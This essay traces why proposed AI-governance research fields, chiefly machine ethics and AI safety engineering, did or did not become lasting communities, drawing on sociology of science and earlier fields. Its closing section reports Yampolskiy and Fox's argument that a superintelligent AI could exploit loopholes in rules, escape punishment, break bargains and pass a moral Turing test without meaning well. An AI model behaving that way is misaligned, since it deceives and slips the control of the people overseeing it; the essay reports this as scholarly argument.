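# Why some proposed fields for governing AI became lasting research communities and others did not

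## How a research field forms, and how to tell whether it has lasted

Since about 2005, researchers, funders, companies and governments have proposed new research fields to make artificial intelligence (AI) behave well, or to make sure that people use it well. They include machine ethics, AI safety engineering, value alignment, algorithmic fairness, responsible AI, trustworthy AI, machine behaviour and cooperative AI. Their proponents shared many concerns, but only some of the fields now have their own conferences, employers and students. Others merged into neighbouring fields or stayed small, and some of the names are now used mainly in policy papers and company documents.

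A research field is a group of researchers who share problems, methods, places to publish and ways of training newcomers. Thousands of people can write about the same topic without reading one another, so a shared topic is not enough to make a field. In a field, someone can give a new student a problem that others regard as open, teach a method for working on it, and suggest a place to send the result where reviewers will know how to judge it. Field-building is deliberate work to create these conditions, usually by paying for workshops, fellowships, courses, centres and prizes.

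A field's survival is a social fact that needs explaining. Neither survival nor failure is evidence of whether the field's ideas were right.

### Why conferences count for more than journals

In most disciplines the founders of a new field would want a journal. In computer science they want a conference or, failing that, a workshop. The Computing Research Association's *Evaluating Computer Scientists and Engineers For Promotion and Tenure*, a memo from August 1999, gives the reasons. A conference paper took about seven months to reach print and a journal paper one to two years. Conferences gave each paper four or five reviews, journals two or three, and the leading conferences were generally harder to get into than the leading journals. The memo is advocacy, since its three authors were computer scientists who wanted tenure committees to count conference papers, but the preference it describes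 is real. Vrettas and Sanderson, in *Conferences vs. journals in computer science*, went through the venues that Australia's research assessment listed in 2010. Computer science accounted for 1,489 of the 1,952 conferences, or 76 percent, and only 4 percent of the journals. (The people who compiled the computer science list also seem to have been generous about what they let in.)

The choice of conference matters, however. Vrettas and Sanderson compared citations to about 195,000 conference papers and 108,000 journal papers, and found that a small number of elite conferences had the highest citation rates of any kind of publication, while conferences as a whole did no better than journals. NeurIPS, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, is one of the elite conferences in AI. Its main track received 21,575 valid submissions in 2025 and accepted 5,290 of them, about a quarter,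 according to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). The conference also attracts papers that journals have already accepted. NeurIPS (2026) lists 88 of them for that year's meeting and gives "increased visibility" as one of the aims.

A workshop is a short meeting attached to a larger conference, with its own organisers and call for papers. It is an easy way for people who do not yet have a field to get a room, an audience and a place on the programme. NeurIPS accepted only 102 of the 477 workshop proposals it received for December 2026 (NeurIPS, 2026). In 2025 it also opened a track for position papers, which argue for a view or a direction rather than report a result, and received nearly 700 initial submissions (NeurIPS, 2025). The founders of the fields discussed here came too early for that track and had to publish their manifestos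 elsewhere.

People proposing a new field often publish their ideas as preprints, manuscripts posted on a public server such as arXiv before peer review or without it. For *Everyone Else Does It* (2025), Zhou, Chen and colleagues interviewed 15 people in AI and human-computer interaction, nine of whom described preprinting as a norm of their community. Preprinting brings attention, records when a researcher claimed an idea, and avoids slow or erratic reviewing. Fifteen interviews cannot show how widespread these motives are. Zhou and colleagues also cite an estimate that about 77 percent of computer science preprints on arXiv later appear in a reviewed venue. Preprints appeal to people starting a field because nobody has to agree beforehand that the subject counts as computer science. But posting a preprint does not provide reviewers who know the subject, or a meeting where a student might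 find a supervisor.

### Fields as the work of movements

*A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements* (Frickel and Gross, 2005) explains how people come to create and fill a field's venues in much the way that sociologists explain political movements. It defines a scientific/intellectual movement as a collective effort to pursue a research programme against resistance from other researchers. A lone author with many readers does not qualify, because a movement requires organised joint action, and neither does a group whose new topic meets no resistance. The effort is political in a modest sense, because people who want a discipline to study something new also want some of the jobs, money and attention that others already hold. Movements are temporary. Some fail, and a lasting field is roughly what remains when one succeeds and its members no longer have to justify the field's existence.

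The theory has four propositions about what makes such movements more likely to appear or succeed. Law and economics, which analyses legal rules with the tools of economics, illustrates them well. *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (Muehlhauser, 2017) provides the facts, relying here on Steven Teles's history of the conservative legal movement in the United States.

A movement is more likely to emerge when high-status researchers have complaints about the main tendencies of their discipline. Complaining is risky, and a professor with a secure post can bear the risk more easily than a doctoral student. Douglas Baird, later dean of the University of Chicago Law School, recalled that people like Richard Posner would spend six weeks studying family law and then write articles explaining that everyone in the field was wrong. Newcomers to a field can also raise complaints. *Mechanisms and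 intellectual movements*, an essay on the theory, mentions Frickel and Gross's example of the women and African American scholars who entered urban studies in the 1960s and found that the prevailing wisdom did not fit their experience.

A field is then more likely to succeed if its members can get research money, jobs, prestige and sometimes rare equipment or data. From the early 1980s the John M. Olin Foundation paid for law and economics programmes at elite American law schools. Once Chicago, Yale and Harvard had them, other schools felt they had to keep up, and eight more followed between 1986 and 1989. Olin and other conservative foundations spent at least $4.45 million on the subject from 1985 to 1989.

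Frickel and Gross also expect a movement to do better when it has more places where members can spend time with potential recruits, such as laboratories, conferences, research retreats and university departments. Henry Manne, the chief organiser of law and economics, ran seminars lasting several weeks that taught economics to law professors, and a separate programme for federal judges. By 1990, 40 percent of federal judges had attended one of his seminars. He also set up fellowships for economics students who wanted a law degree, and 16 of the 33 fellows went on to academic posts.

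The remaining proposition is that members have to frame their ideas in a way that resonates with what people in the discipline already care about. Other parts of the conservative legal movement did this badly for years. In 1980 Michael Horowitz wrote a report for the Scaife Foundation which argued that the movement relied too heavily on business and that young lawyers needed to see that they could be both conservative and caring. Several foundations changed what they funded in response to the report.

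In this theory, complaints help to explain how a movement starts, while resources, recruiting places and framing help to explain whether it succeeds. A famous founder therefore does not guarantee later success. *Mechanisms and intellectual movements* objects to the phrase "general theory", arguing that the propositions are generalisations about helpful and unhelpful conditions, with little about how these operate in particular cases. The objection seems right, because an observer can use the propositions to decide where to look, but not to judge how much money is enough or whether clever framing can make up for a lack of jobs.

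In July 2014 Luke Muehlhauser, who later wrote the case studies, interviewed Frickel for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit concerned with risks from advanced AI. In MIRI's *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements*, Frickel says the belief that the best new ideas drive science is largely mistaken. He calls new ideas "necessary but insufficient" and says the ones that win are those whose champions build networks and alliances around them. His example is climate change, where scientists had the data and a theory to explain them, but the people who denied the problem organised first and blocked policy in the United States. The example also shows that a movement can win with bad ideas, which goes further than Frickel's point.

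When Muehlhauser asked which follow-up studies mattered most, Frickel named several that extended the theory but said scholars had tended to add to the framework rather than challenge it. The theory had therefore not been tested much in the nine years since its publication. Frickel also acknowledged that a case study gives rich detail about one instance but does not yield general knowledge. Frickel wanted explicit comparisons between disciplines and countries, and a way to find out whether new fields emerge in waves, as women's studies, African American studies and Chicano studies seem to have done in the 1970s.

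### What earlier fields suggest

Muehlhauser's 2017 study is a rough comparison written for the Open Philanthropy Project (now Coefficient Giving), a grant-maker that expected to apply the lessons to AI. He chose cases that resembled research on risks from advanced AI as it stood in mid-2016 and that had good written histories. The study's main finding is that most of the obvious methods (workshops, conferences, fellowships, courses, professorships, centres) have a long record and often work. But he took his candidates partly from published collections about what philanthropists had achieved, so the sample probably leans towards cases in which the methods worked. He looked fairly thoroughly at bioethics and describes his work on the rest as quicker and more impressionistic.

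For decades American doctors were the presumed authorities on medical ethics. From the 1960s they faced new questions, raised by techniques such as heart transplants and by scandals such as the Tuskegee experiment, in which government doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated. Most doctors saw these questions as a distraction from medicine. Theologians and philosophers took them up full-time and began to call themselves bioethicists. When courts and government commissions needed experts in the 1970s and 1980s, bioethicists were the ones available. They also took over the teaching of medical ethics. None of the 94 US medical schools that answered a 1972 survey required a course in the subject, but by 1984, 84 percent of schools did. Doctors had written no textbooks because the course had hardly existed, so instructors used one by two bioethicists, and new doctors learned to discuss ethics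 in its terms.

The best evidence that the bioethicists filled a gap comes from Europe. Robert Baker, a historian of bioethics whom Muehlhauser quotes, points out that European doctors faced the same new technologies. But medical societies in Britain and the Netherlands kept their authority over ethics, and bioethicists there remained second-tier. If technology alone had created the field, bioethics should have done as well in Europe.

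Early funding also mattered. Muehlhauser estimates that the early funders spent $10 million to $20 million from the late 1960s through the 1970s. The Kennedy Foundation paid for the Kennedy Institute of Ethics, which opened in 1971 and within three years had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students. He suspects that bioethics would have grown much more slowly without such donors, though he admits this is hard to know. Bioethics fits Frickel and Gross's account less well on another point, because its founders came largely from outside medicine and had little standing in it.

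Cryonics and molecular nanotechnology did not become lasting research fields. Cryonics is the practice of freezing people whom medicine can no longer keep alive, in the hope that future doctors will revive them; companies had preserved only about 250 people by the time of Muehlhauser's study. Molecular nanotechnology is Eric Drexler's proposal for tiny machines that would build almost anything atom by atom. Advocates of both courted the general public before they had done much technical work, and they dismissed the established scientists in the closest fields, cryobiology and chemistry, who were their most natural source of recruits and grants. Those scientists resented the publicity and shut them out. According to one cryonicist's account, which may well be biased, cryobiologists changed the bylaws of their professional society to keep cryonicists from joining.

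Muehlhauser first gives a simpler explanation, which is that perhaps neither technology is feasible and scientists in neighboring fields could see this. He is very unsure whether the quarrels had a separate effect. The contrast with bioethics still suggests that they may have. Bioethicists annoyed doctors too, but they had taken up subjects that doctors did not want, and they got their students and money elsewhere.

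### Umbrella terms

A name can also attract money before much of a field exists. Rip and Voß (2013), in *Umbrella Terms as Mediators in the Governance of emerging Science and Technology*, describe how a broad label connects varied research to a public concern, so that scientists, funders and policymakers with different aims can work together under one name. Scientists make promises about their research, and officials look for promising areas they can justify funding. If both sides settle on the same phrase, programmes, centres and journals start to form around it.

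Nanotechnology is a strong example of this. In the 1990s many scientists who worked at that scale were happy to call their work materials science or chemistry. Then President Clinton announced the US National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2000, other governments did not want to lag behind, and institutes changed their names to include the word. Publishers had launched 18 nano-journals by 1998 and 165 by 2010. Drexler lost out during the same period. Muehlhauser's account emphasizes the earlier friction with chemists. Rip and Voß offer a compatible explanation that puts more weight on the label. They argue that once it brought in money, it mattered who could use it, and it became common to call Drexler's programme science fiction.

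Research on sustainability had plenty of political goodwill but, up to 2013, no agreed name. "Global change research", "earth system science" and "sustainability science" all competed. The expected benefit was global, so national funders had less reason to pay for the research. Some researchers relabelled their existing work to qualify for grants. Rip and Voß expect that when an umbrella term goes out of fashion, the institutes, journals and working relationships will remain. Both had worked in the fields they describe, and in 2013 their claim was more a forecast than a finding. It is just as easy to imagine the reverse, in which a phrase stays in official documents although few researchers organise their work around it.

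### Four yardsticks and four outcomes

An observer can check the funding, venues, institutional home and technical content of any of these fields without first deciding whether its ideas are right. Checking funding means finding out who pays for the work and whether it would continue if the largest funder left. Venues are the recurring conferences, workshops, journals and forums where people review, publish or discuss the work. An institutional home is a university centre, company team, non-profit or public body that employs people to do the work. Technical content is the problems, methods and measurements that a newcomer can learn and apply, and that others can use to judge the result.

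The criteria of funding, venues and institutional homes follow fairly directly from Frickel and Gross. Technical content does not, since none of their propositions covers whether the ideas give a newcomer anything to do. It is included because of how computer scientists judge research. The Computing Research Association memo quotes the computer scientist Fred Brooks, who points out that in a discipline that studies things people make, anyone can make something new, so a researcher has to show that the new thing is better. Reviewers who think this way will probably be hard on a proposal that offers no way to tell a better system from a worse one, however well funded it is. Framing is a poor criterion because almost any slogan looks well chosen once the field that used it has grown.

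One outcome is a lasting community, which keeps recruiting newcomers and running its own venues after its founders have left and its first grants have ended. Another is absorption, in which a field's questions or methods continue in another field while its own name and venues fade. A third is small survival, as in cryonics, where a few people and organisations have kept going for decades without much growth. A fourth is a label without a community, a term that companies and officials use but few researchers would give as their field.

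If a field counts as lasting because it has conferences and employers, then conferences and employers cannot also be the reason it lasted. To avoid this circularity, we can check which of the four were in place early and which arrived only after the field had begun to grow. The order matters because donors and universities like to back fields that are already doing well.

The cases, with the approximate date of each proposal:

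- 2005, machine ethics: building machines that themselves make ethically acceptable decisions, the subject of a symposium that autumn.
- 2011, AI safety engineering: treating AI as a safety-critical technology, Roman Yampolskiy's alternative to machine ethics.
- 2014, value alignment: making AI systems pursue what people intend or value, in Stuart Russell's phrase; "AI alignment" later replaced it.
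- 2014, algorithmic fairness: measuring and correcting unequal treatment by automated decisions, at first in a NeurIPS workshop.
- Late 2010s, responsible AI: an umbrella term, mostly in companies and public bodies, for practices and roles meant to keep AI use acceptable.
- 2019, trustworthy AI: an umbrella term for a list of properties that an AI system should have, from a European Union expert group.
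- 2019, machine behaviour: studying AI systems by observation, much as biologists study animals, the proposal of an article in *Nature*.
- 2021, cooperative AI: getting AI systems to cooperate with people and with one another, the theme of a commentary in *Nature*.

Eight cases are too few to separate the effects of four yardsticks. Even if each yardstick were a yes or no, there would be sixteen possible combinations, and eight cases could cover at most half of them. The cases also aren't independent, because the same boom in AI helped all of them. *Position* (2025), a paper on the strain that growing numbers of papers put on conferences, reports that AI publications have risen almost exponentially over the past decade. *Behind the Paper Explosion* (2026) traces nearly all the growth in computer science papers to growth in the number of authors. Almost any label that researchers attached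 to AI in those years could have collected more papers. If new fields come in waves, as Frickel suspects, these eight may all belong to the same wave, and comparing them would not show what started it.

The list also includes only proposals that somebody named and publicised. Attempts that failed before that point left little trace, so the list understates how often field-building fails. Some of the verdicts are early. Cooperative AI is about five years old, whereas law and economics took some thirty years to take hold beyond a handful of law schools.

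## Machine ethics: building machines that reason about right and wrong

Machine ethics, the earliest of the eight proposals, developed alongside computer ethics, an older field that studies what people do with computers, such as copying files or collecting private data. Machine ethicists wanted the machine itself to weigh the options and pick an acceptable one. They had a name, a founding meeting and a research agenda nine years before the first workshop on algorithmic fairness, and they are still publishing. But the field has stayed small, and successive surveys have found that researchers have no agreed way to tell whether one system is better than another.

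### The 2005 symposium

AAAI, the main American society of AI researchers, held a symposium on machine ethics in autumn 2005. Michael Anderson, a computer scientist at the University of Hartford, co-chaired it and edited the papers with Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher at the University of Connecticut, and Chris Armen, a computer scientist at Amherst College. The philosophers James Moor, Colin Allen, Christopher Grau and Thomas Powers contributed, as did Bruce McLaren, Rafal Rzepka and Kenji Araki from computing. Selmer Bringsjord's group contributed work in formal logic. Marcello Guarini, a philosopher who had trained a neural network, drew on both philosophy and computing.

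The contents list from AAAI (2005) has 19 papers, and judging by their titles, more than half seem to offer arguments rather than software. Their topics include Asimov's laws of robotics, the legal status of a "nonbiological machine" and the paradox of social robots. Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006), in *Why Machine Ethics?*, mention four computational contributions: a program that learned to apply duties about informed consent, a mechanised logic of obligation, a neural network for judging moral cases, and a tool for comparing cases. Their list may be incomplete, and a few other titles in the contents list suggest at least a design.

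The software was modest. Guarini's network learned to classify cases of killing and letting die. It gave plausible answers to new cases, but he concluded that moral reasoning requires more than learning from cases. McLaren's program SIROCCO retrieved principles and past cases relevant to a new dilemma in engineering ethics, but did this worse than an ethics review board.

A special issue of the magazine *IEEE Intelligent Systems* followed in 2006. Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006) admitted there, in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, that computing people's ethical beliefs might seem impossible. Their first reason for trying was to prevent harm by increasingly autonomous machines. The Andersons thought their hardest task might be convincing other AI researchers that machines needed ethical principles at all.

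### Implicit and explicit ethical agents

Moor gave the field its most cited distinction, between four kinds of ethical robots. His Philosophy Now article *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* starts with machines that only have ethical effects, such as a digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time, or the robot jockeys that replaced exploited children in Qatar's camel races. An implicit ethical agent is a machine whose designers built good behaviour into it. A cash machine, for example, pays out the right amount because somebody programmed it to, although its software contains nothing about honesty.

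An explicit ethical agent represents ethical considerations and uses them to work out what to do, much as a chess program represents the board and works out a move. A full ethical agent, Moor's last category, can also justify its judgments and has consciousness, intentions and free will; adult humans are the only known examples.

Most machine ethicists aimed to build explicit agents. This gave them a subject of their own, because engineers who make autopilots and medical devices safe were already producing implicit ones. The Andersons gave two reasons for this choice. An explicit agent can justify an action by citing the principle behind it, and people will want such justifications before they trust a machine with decisions that affect them. A general principle can also guide the machine in situations its programmers did not foresee.

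Critics objected that a machine without consciousness or free will cannot be moral. The Andersons replied that those properties matter for holding someone responsible, but that a machine can do the right thing and cite an acceptable reason without being blameworthy when it fails. Allen and colleagues similarly set aside whether such a machine could be moral and asked only how to make machines act as if they were moral agents.

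### From a utilitarian sum to MedEthEx

The Andersons began with the ethical theory that looks most like arithmetic. Act utilitarianism holds that the right action is the one with the best total consequences for everyone it affects. Their program Jeremy, which they named after Jeremy Bentham, asked the user for three numbers per person and action: the intensity of the pleasure or displeasure, from 2 to −2, its duration, for example in days, and its probability. It then computed

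total net pleasure = Σ (intensity × duration × probability),

adding over all the people affected, and recommended the action with the highest total. Suppose that an action has a 50 percent chance of giving one person intense pleasure (2) for three days, and is certain to give another person mild displeasure (−1) for two days. The total is 2 × 3 × 0.5 − 1 × 2 × 1 = 1, so the action beats doing nothing.

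The Andersons thought that a machine might add up the benefits and harms of each action better than people, who estimate rather than calculate, favour themselves and overlook options. But they accepted the standard criticism that this method can justify sacrificing one person's rights to benefit others. So they turned to W. D. Ross, a philosopher who held that people have several duties, any of which a stronger duty can override in a particular case. Ross's theory does not include a procedure for deciding which duty is stronger, and the Andersons proposed to learn one from examples.

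Their medical adviser, MedEthEx, dealt with a single dilemma. When a competent adult refuses a treatment that a health-care worker recommended, should the worker try again to change the patient's mind or accept the refusal? Three duties bear on the choice: respect for the patient's autonomy, nonmaleficence (not harming the patient) and beneficence (promoting the patient's welfare). Each action gets a score on each duty, from +2 for fully satisfying it to −2 for severely violating it.

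In an invented case that illustrates the numbers, a patient refuses treatment out of an irrational fear, so the refusal is not fully autonomous. Without treatment, the patient will suffer some harm and lose a large benefit.

| Duty | Try again | Accept the refusal | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respect for autonomy | −1 | +1 | −2 |
| Nonmaleficence | +1 | −1 | +2 |
| Beneficence | +2 | −2 | +4 |

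The program subtracts the second column from the first and checks the differences against its learned rule. Under that rule, the worker should challenge a refusal that is not fully autonomous if accepting it would involve any violation of nonmaleficence or a severe violation of beneficence. These conditions are met when the autonomy difference is −2 or higher and either the nonmaleficence difference is at least 1 or the beneficence difference is at least 3. The invented case meets them, so the program advises the worker to try again. If the patient had refused because of a settled religious conviction, accepting would score +2 on autonomy, the difference would be −3, and the program would advise the worker to accept the refusal, however bad the medical consequences.

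MedEthEx found its rule by inductive logic programming, which derives logical rules from examples. The program started from the hypothesis that every action is preferable to every other. The Andersons gave it four cases with the right answer, and the same four with the actions reversed as examples of wrong answers. The program added and tightened conditions until the rule covered all the right answers and none of the wrong ones. The dilemma had only 18 possible cases under this scoring, and the rule gave the correct answer in the 14 the program had not seen.

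This evidence is weaker than it sounds. The Andersons took the correct answers from a discussion of similar cases in one book on medical decisions, and assumed that bioethicists agreed with those answers. They also said nobody had stated the rule explicitly before, and offered this as evidence that machines could help advance ethics. That may be true, but the rule is short, and many doctors would probably have guessed it.

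They reused the rule in EthEl, a system that reminds elderly patients to take their medicine. A doctor enters how much harm a missed dose could do, how much good the medicine should do, and how many hours each would take. The duty scores change as time passes, until reminding the patient, or eventually alerting the doctor, becomes preferable to leaving the patient alone.

The method worked because the problem was tiny. With Ross's seven duties and five possible scores on each, a single action could have 5⁷, or 78,125, different profiles. A learning program does not have to be trained on all of them, but it does need a good sample of cases on which ethicists agree, and the Andersons had chosen medicine partly because ethicists agreed more there than elsewhere. Someone also has to turn each real situation into scores. Most of the ethical work is in deciding, for example, whether a frightened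 patient's autonomy counts as +1 or +2, and in MedEthEx that depended on a person's answers to the program's questions.

### Two books and a Navy grant

Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen published *Moral Machines* with Oxford University Press in 2009, and the Andersons edited *Machine Ethics* for Cambridge University Press in 2011. Vishwanath and Slavkovik count both pairs among the first to formalise the field and its name. The books did not settle whether the project was feasible. In *Can we Develop Artificial Agents Capable of Making Good Moral Decisions?*, Tavani (2011) quotes the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who gave a 2008 talk on why ethics is a high hurdle for AI.

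A National Science Foundation grant helped pay for the Andersons' early work, but the US military provided much more money. Tucker (2014) reported in *Now The Military Is Going To Build Robots That Have Morals* that the Office of Naval Research had awarded $7.5 million over five years to researchers at Tufts, Rensselaer, Brown, Yale and Georgetown in 2014. This was a large sum for such a small field, though less than early donors had spent on bioethics. The Navy's programme officer was Paul Bello, according to Rensselaer's *Teaching Robots Right from Wrong*. A Paul Bello had also co-written the 2005 symposium paper on mechanised logic with Bringsjord, who worked on the Navy project.

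The team wanted to find out what human moral competence consists of, model it, and demonstrate robots that could reason ethically when goals conflict. Tufts University's project page, *Moral Competence in Computational Architectures for Robots*, describes a layered design in which a fast program flags ethically charged situations and slower, more expressive logics handle them. The page lists dozens of publications, up to 2019. One of them, on the different moral norms people apply to humans and robots, won a best paper award at the 2015 conference on human-robot interaction. Another won an award at a 2017 conference on autonomous agents, but it was about how a robot learns objects and actions from spoken instructions.

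The grant therefore produced respectable research, much of it for people in established fields. The team published in robotics, cognitive science and general AI venues, and its members could carry on as roboticists or psychologists when the money ran out. Donors to law and economics, by contrast, had funded programmes under that name in law schools. The Navy project employed people for five years but did not create a machine ethics department or annual conference.

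### Asking the public: the Moral Machine and Delphi

Rzepka and Araki suggested in 2005 that a machine might do better to imitate millions of ordinary people than a few ethicists. They proposed searching the web for opinions about an action and counting the approving and disapproving words. Two later projects pursued the general idea with far more data.

The Moral Machine was a website where visitors decided whom a driverless car should spare in an unavoidable crash. The results appeared in *Nature* in 2018 and covered about 40 million decisions by people in 233 countries and territories. Respondents tended to spare more people over fewer and the young over the old, but the strength of these preferences varied between groups of countries. The experiment only measured human opinion, but *Computational Machine Ethics* (Zhong, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes how Ritesh Noothigattu and colleagues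 used the data to build a system that could make such decisions. They modeled individual people's preferences and combined the models into one that represented the group, so that the car's choice would in effect be decided by vote.

Delphi (2021) was a language model that gave moral verdicts on everyday situations. Users could ask it an open question, whether a statement was right, or which of two actions was worse. Its developers trained it on a large collection of people's moral judgments, and its answers often agreed with human judgments. Members of the public soon found that some answers were inconsistent or offensive, and that rewording a question could change the verdict.

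Zeerak Talat and colleagues objected to the Delphi project itself. They argued that Delphi's training data described what some people think, but that anyone who asks a machine what is right will treat the answer as advice. They also thought that moral questions are not tests for a machine to pass, and that automating the answers discourages debate. Zhong and colleagues record these criticisms and several follow-up studies, so Delphi did give other researchers something to build on. By the Andersons' standard, though, it was a step back from MedEthEx. It could judge thousands of situations that MedEthEx could not represent, but it stated no principle to justify its verdicts.

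### What the surveys found

Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues published the most careful survey, *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, in 2020, with some funding from the Swiss defence department. They searched eight databases, followed up references, and kept only papers that described an ethical machine in enough detail to build it. Fifteen years after the symposium, they found 49 papers describing 48 machines. When an author had several papers on similar systems, they usually included only one, so the number understates the field's output, but it is still small.

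More than half of the papers had either no evaluation or an informal one, such as a few example scenarios. The Andersons' Jeremy, for example, had no evaluation. Of the rest, about half used tests and half used formal proofs. Papers rarely came with code, and about three-quarters of the systems needed a person to prepare the input. The field had no benchmarks (standard sets of tasks for comparing systems) and no agreement on what the correct output would be.

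Tolmeijer and colleagues also classified the field, using a scheme from the sociologist Richard Whitley, as a "polycentric oligarchy", in which separate groups confirm their own assumptions and hardly talk to one another. Some groups worked on norms among software agents, others translated ethical theories into logic, and others used machine learning. The survey also mistakenly credits the term "friendly AI" to Roman Yampolskiy rather than Eliezer Yudkowsky, which suggests that the field was distant from AI safety as well.

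Research then moved towards machine learning. In *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024) reviewed work on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards and penalties. They cut 605 search results to 62 papers according to the introduction, or 48 according to a figure caption. The number of papers had risen since 2020 and peaked in 2023, the last full year covered. That could be a revival, but AI publications of all kinds were rising steeply in those years.

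Few machine ethics teams used the same test settings, and they usually compared an ethical agent with one that had no ethics, which is an easy baseline to beat. In two papers, an agent learned to play a vegan version of Pac-Man in which eating the ghosts was wrong. One team wrote several papers about a game in which agents had to put rubbish in a bin instead of throwing it at each other. Vishwanath and colleagues found it hard to see some of the examples as ethical problems rather than preferences or ordinary constraints. They also described machine ethics as a field that is not very large, is scattered over many venues, and has no precisely defined relation to AI alignment.

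The 2025 survey by Zhong and colleagues, in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, covers a selection of papers rather than all of them. Nearly half of the papers on systems that started from rules or theories included no evaluation. Most of the papers on systems that learned from data included one, often because the data contained human judgments to compare with. Researchers made some progress on shared tests. The ETHICS dataset, which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published in 2021, contains everyday scenarios with clear answers, grouped under headings such as justice, duty and virtue. Delphi's developers used it, and so did researchers who evaluated ChatGPT. But Zhong and colleagues found no standard metric, and they think many of the difficulties McLaren listed in 2006 persist.

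*Trends and challenges in machine ethics* (Krah and Tröschel, 2026), published in the journal *AI and Ethics*, gives an update on implementations of artificial moral agents. The German computing institute OFFIS lists the paper under a programme on the energy system of Lower Saxony. So people were still surveying machine ethics after 21 years, though at least some of them had their institutional base in another field.

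### Objections and replies

The most obvious problem is the lack of an agreed ethical theory. Philosophers disagree about whether to prioritize consequences, duties or virtues, so it is unclear which an engineer should implement. The Andersons replied that a machine's ethics cannot be more complete than accepted ethical theory, and does not have to be. They argued that it should be consistent, avoid disputed areas as far as possible, and allow updates when experts settle a question. Tolmeijer and colleagues add that most everyday situations are not dilemmas, and that ordinary people and experts widely agree on how to behave in them.

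This reply is reasonable, but it weakens the case for explicit moral reasoning. Where everyone agrees on the right behaviour, an engineer can often build it in directly, producing one of Moor's implicit agents. Explicit moral reasoning is most useful in unforeseen or contested cases, where agreement is most likely to fail. The Andersons could answer that agreement on individual cases may produce a rule that extends to new ones, as it did with MedEthEx, but nobody has shown this convincingly outside a narrow domain.

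Machine ethics has trouble with benchmarks partly because it lacks a theory. Allen and colleagues pointed out in 2006 that moral behaviour has no specification comparable to winning games for a chess computer. Allen and two other colleagues had earlier proposed a comparative moral Turing test, in which a judge reads pairs of descriptions of how a human and a machine acted in the same dilemma. The machine fails if the judge picks it as the less moral one significantly more often than the human. A machine could pass by behaving as badly as people usually do, so the Andersons preferred to compare it with a trained ethicist. But ethicists disagree too, and majority opinion and the law are also poor standards, since majorities have approved of slavery and the law does not forbid most lies.

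Some researchers avoid the question by proving that a machine follows its specification. Louise Dennis and colleagues did this for a robot meant to keep people from falling into a hole. They proved that the robot would choose an action it predicted would let a person fall only if it predicted a fall for every other action too. The proof guarantees how the program reasons, but it does not show that the specification is good or that the robot's predictions are accurate.

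Critics have also doubted that anyone needs moral machines. In the early years, some said that the subject was science fiction, or that no company would accept the liability. The Andersons answered that sufficiently autonomous machines already existed, and so did the liability. Allen and colleagues pointed to driverless trains, and argued that moral abilities would let people use machines in places that would otherwise be too risky. Yampolskiy's criticism, that engineers should make machines safe rather than ethical, is harder to answer because he accepts the danger but disputes the remedy. Others would have machines advise people and leave the decisions to them. MedEthEx already did that, which suggests that the useful part of machine ethics may not have needed autonomous moral agents.

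### Model constitutions and specifications

By 2025 critics could no longer dismiss machine ethics as science fiction, because huge numbers of people were asking chatbots for advice, some of it moral. Companies had to decide how their models should respond, and some published what they decided. OpenAI first published its Model Spec in 2024. The 2025 versions rank instructions from OpenAI, software developers and users to settle which ones a model should follow when they conflict. In January 2026 Anthropic published a long constitution for its Claude models. It contains a few absolute prohibitions but relies mostly on explaining values and on the model's judgment. It adopts no single ethical theory and puts good ethical practice ahead of theorising.

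Machine ethicists would recognise most of the problems in training a model to follow principles. Helpfulness, honesty and the avoidance of harm can conflict, as Ross's duties do. The Andersons wanted general principles because case-by-case programming fails in situations nobody foresaw, and Anthropic gives much the same reason for explaining its values instead of only listing rules. Wallach and Allen distinguished top-down methods, which start from principles, from bottom-up methods, which learn from examples, and discussed combining them. A company that writes down principles and then trains a model on examples combines the two.

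These models are harder to place among Moor's categories. A chatbot can state a principle and apply it to a new case in good English, which is more than MedEthEx could do. But MedEthEx produced its advice from the same rule that justified it, whereas a language model may give a fluent justification that has little to do with how it reached its answer.

If the companies had absorbed machine ethics, we would expect their work to involve its methods, tests or researchers. The methods are largely missing. Companies do not score duties from −2 to +2 or derive a chatbot's answers in a logic of obligation, and their training methods come mainly from work on learning from human preferences. The tests overlap somewhat, but the ETHICS benchmark came from machine-learning researchers, and the companies do not depend on it.

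Most of the visible movement is in the other direction, with machine ethicists adopting the tools and vocabulary of larger fields. The Navy-funded team published a paper on value alignment in 2017, and Vishwanath and colleagues used "value alignment" as a search term for machine ethics. Oliver Bendel, a machine ethicist who initiated the well-behaved chatbot GOODBOT in 2013, later co-wrote a paper on "moral prompt engineering" for language models, which Robophilosophy's *The Morality Menu as a Model for Siri?* describes.

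The companies mostly rediscovered the old questions independently, though they absorbed a little from the earlier field. They came to these questions because they had to decide how their products should behave, and would probably have done so without the 2005 symposium. They did hire philosophers, including Amanda Askell, the main author of Anthropic's constitution. She had written her doctorate on infinite ethics, the problem of comparing worlds that contain infinitely many people, and had worked on AI policy at OpenAI.

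## AI safety engineering: treating AI as a safety-critical technology

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, thought machine ethics was a mistake, and in October 2011 he told a philosophy conference in Thessaloniki that researchers should make AI safe instead. He called the new field AI safety engineering. Some years later, safety engineers from aviation, carmaking and industrial control took up the same name. They wanted to extend their profession to software that learns. The two groups shared workshops for a while, but they were concerned with different kinds of machines, and the engineers had most of the methods.

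### Yampolskiy's case against machine ethics

Yampolskiy's conference paper *Artificial intelligence safety engineering* came out in 2013. That same year, he and Joshua Fox, a research associate of the Singularity Institute (later renamed MIRI), published a longer version in the philosophy journal *Topoi*.

In *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yampolskiy and Fox complain that most papers on machine ethics only argue about which school of ethics to install. They also object that machine ethicists discuss machines no more intelligent than people, while the danger comes from far more intelligent ones. Rules would not constrain such a machine, because it could find loopholes its makers had missed. The economist Robin Hanson had suggested that law and trade would be enough to keep the peace with robots. Yampolskiy and Fox reply that a machine that can escape punishment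 and needs nothing people can offer has no reason to keep its bargains. They also criticize the moral Turing test, because a machine could pass it by predicting what people would call right without being motivated to do it.

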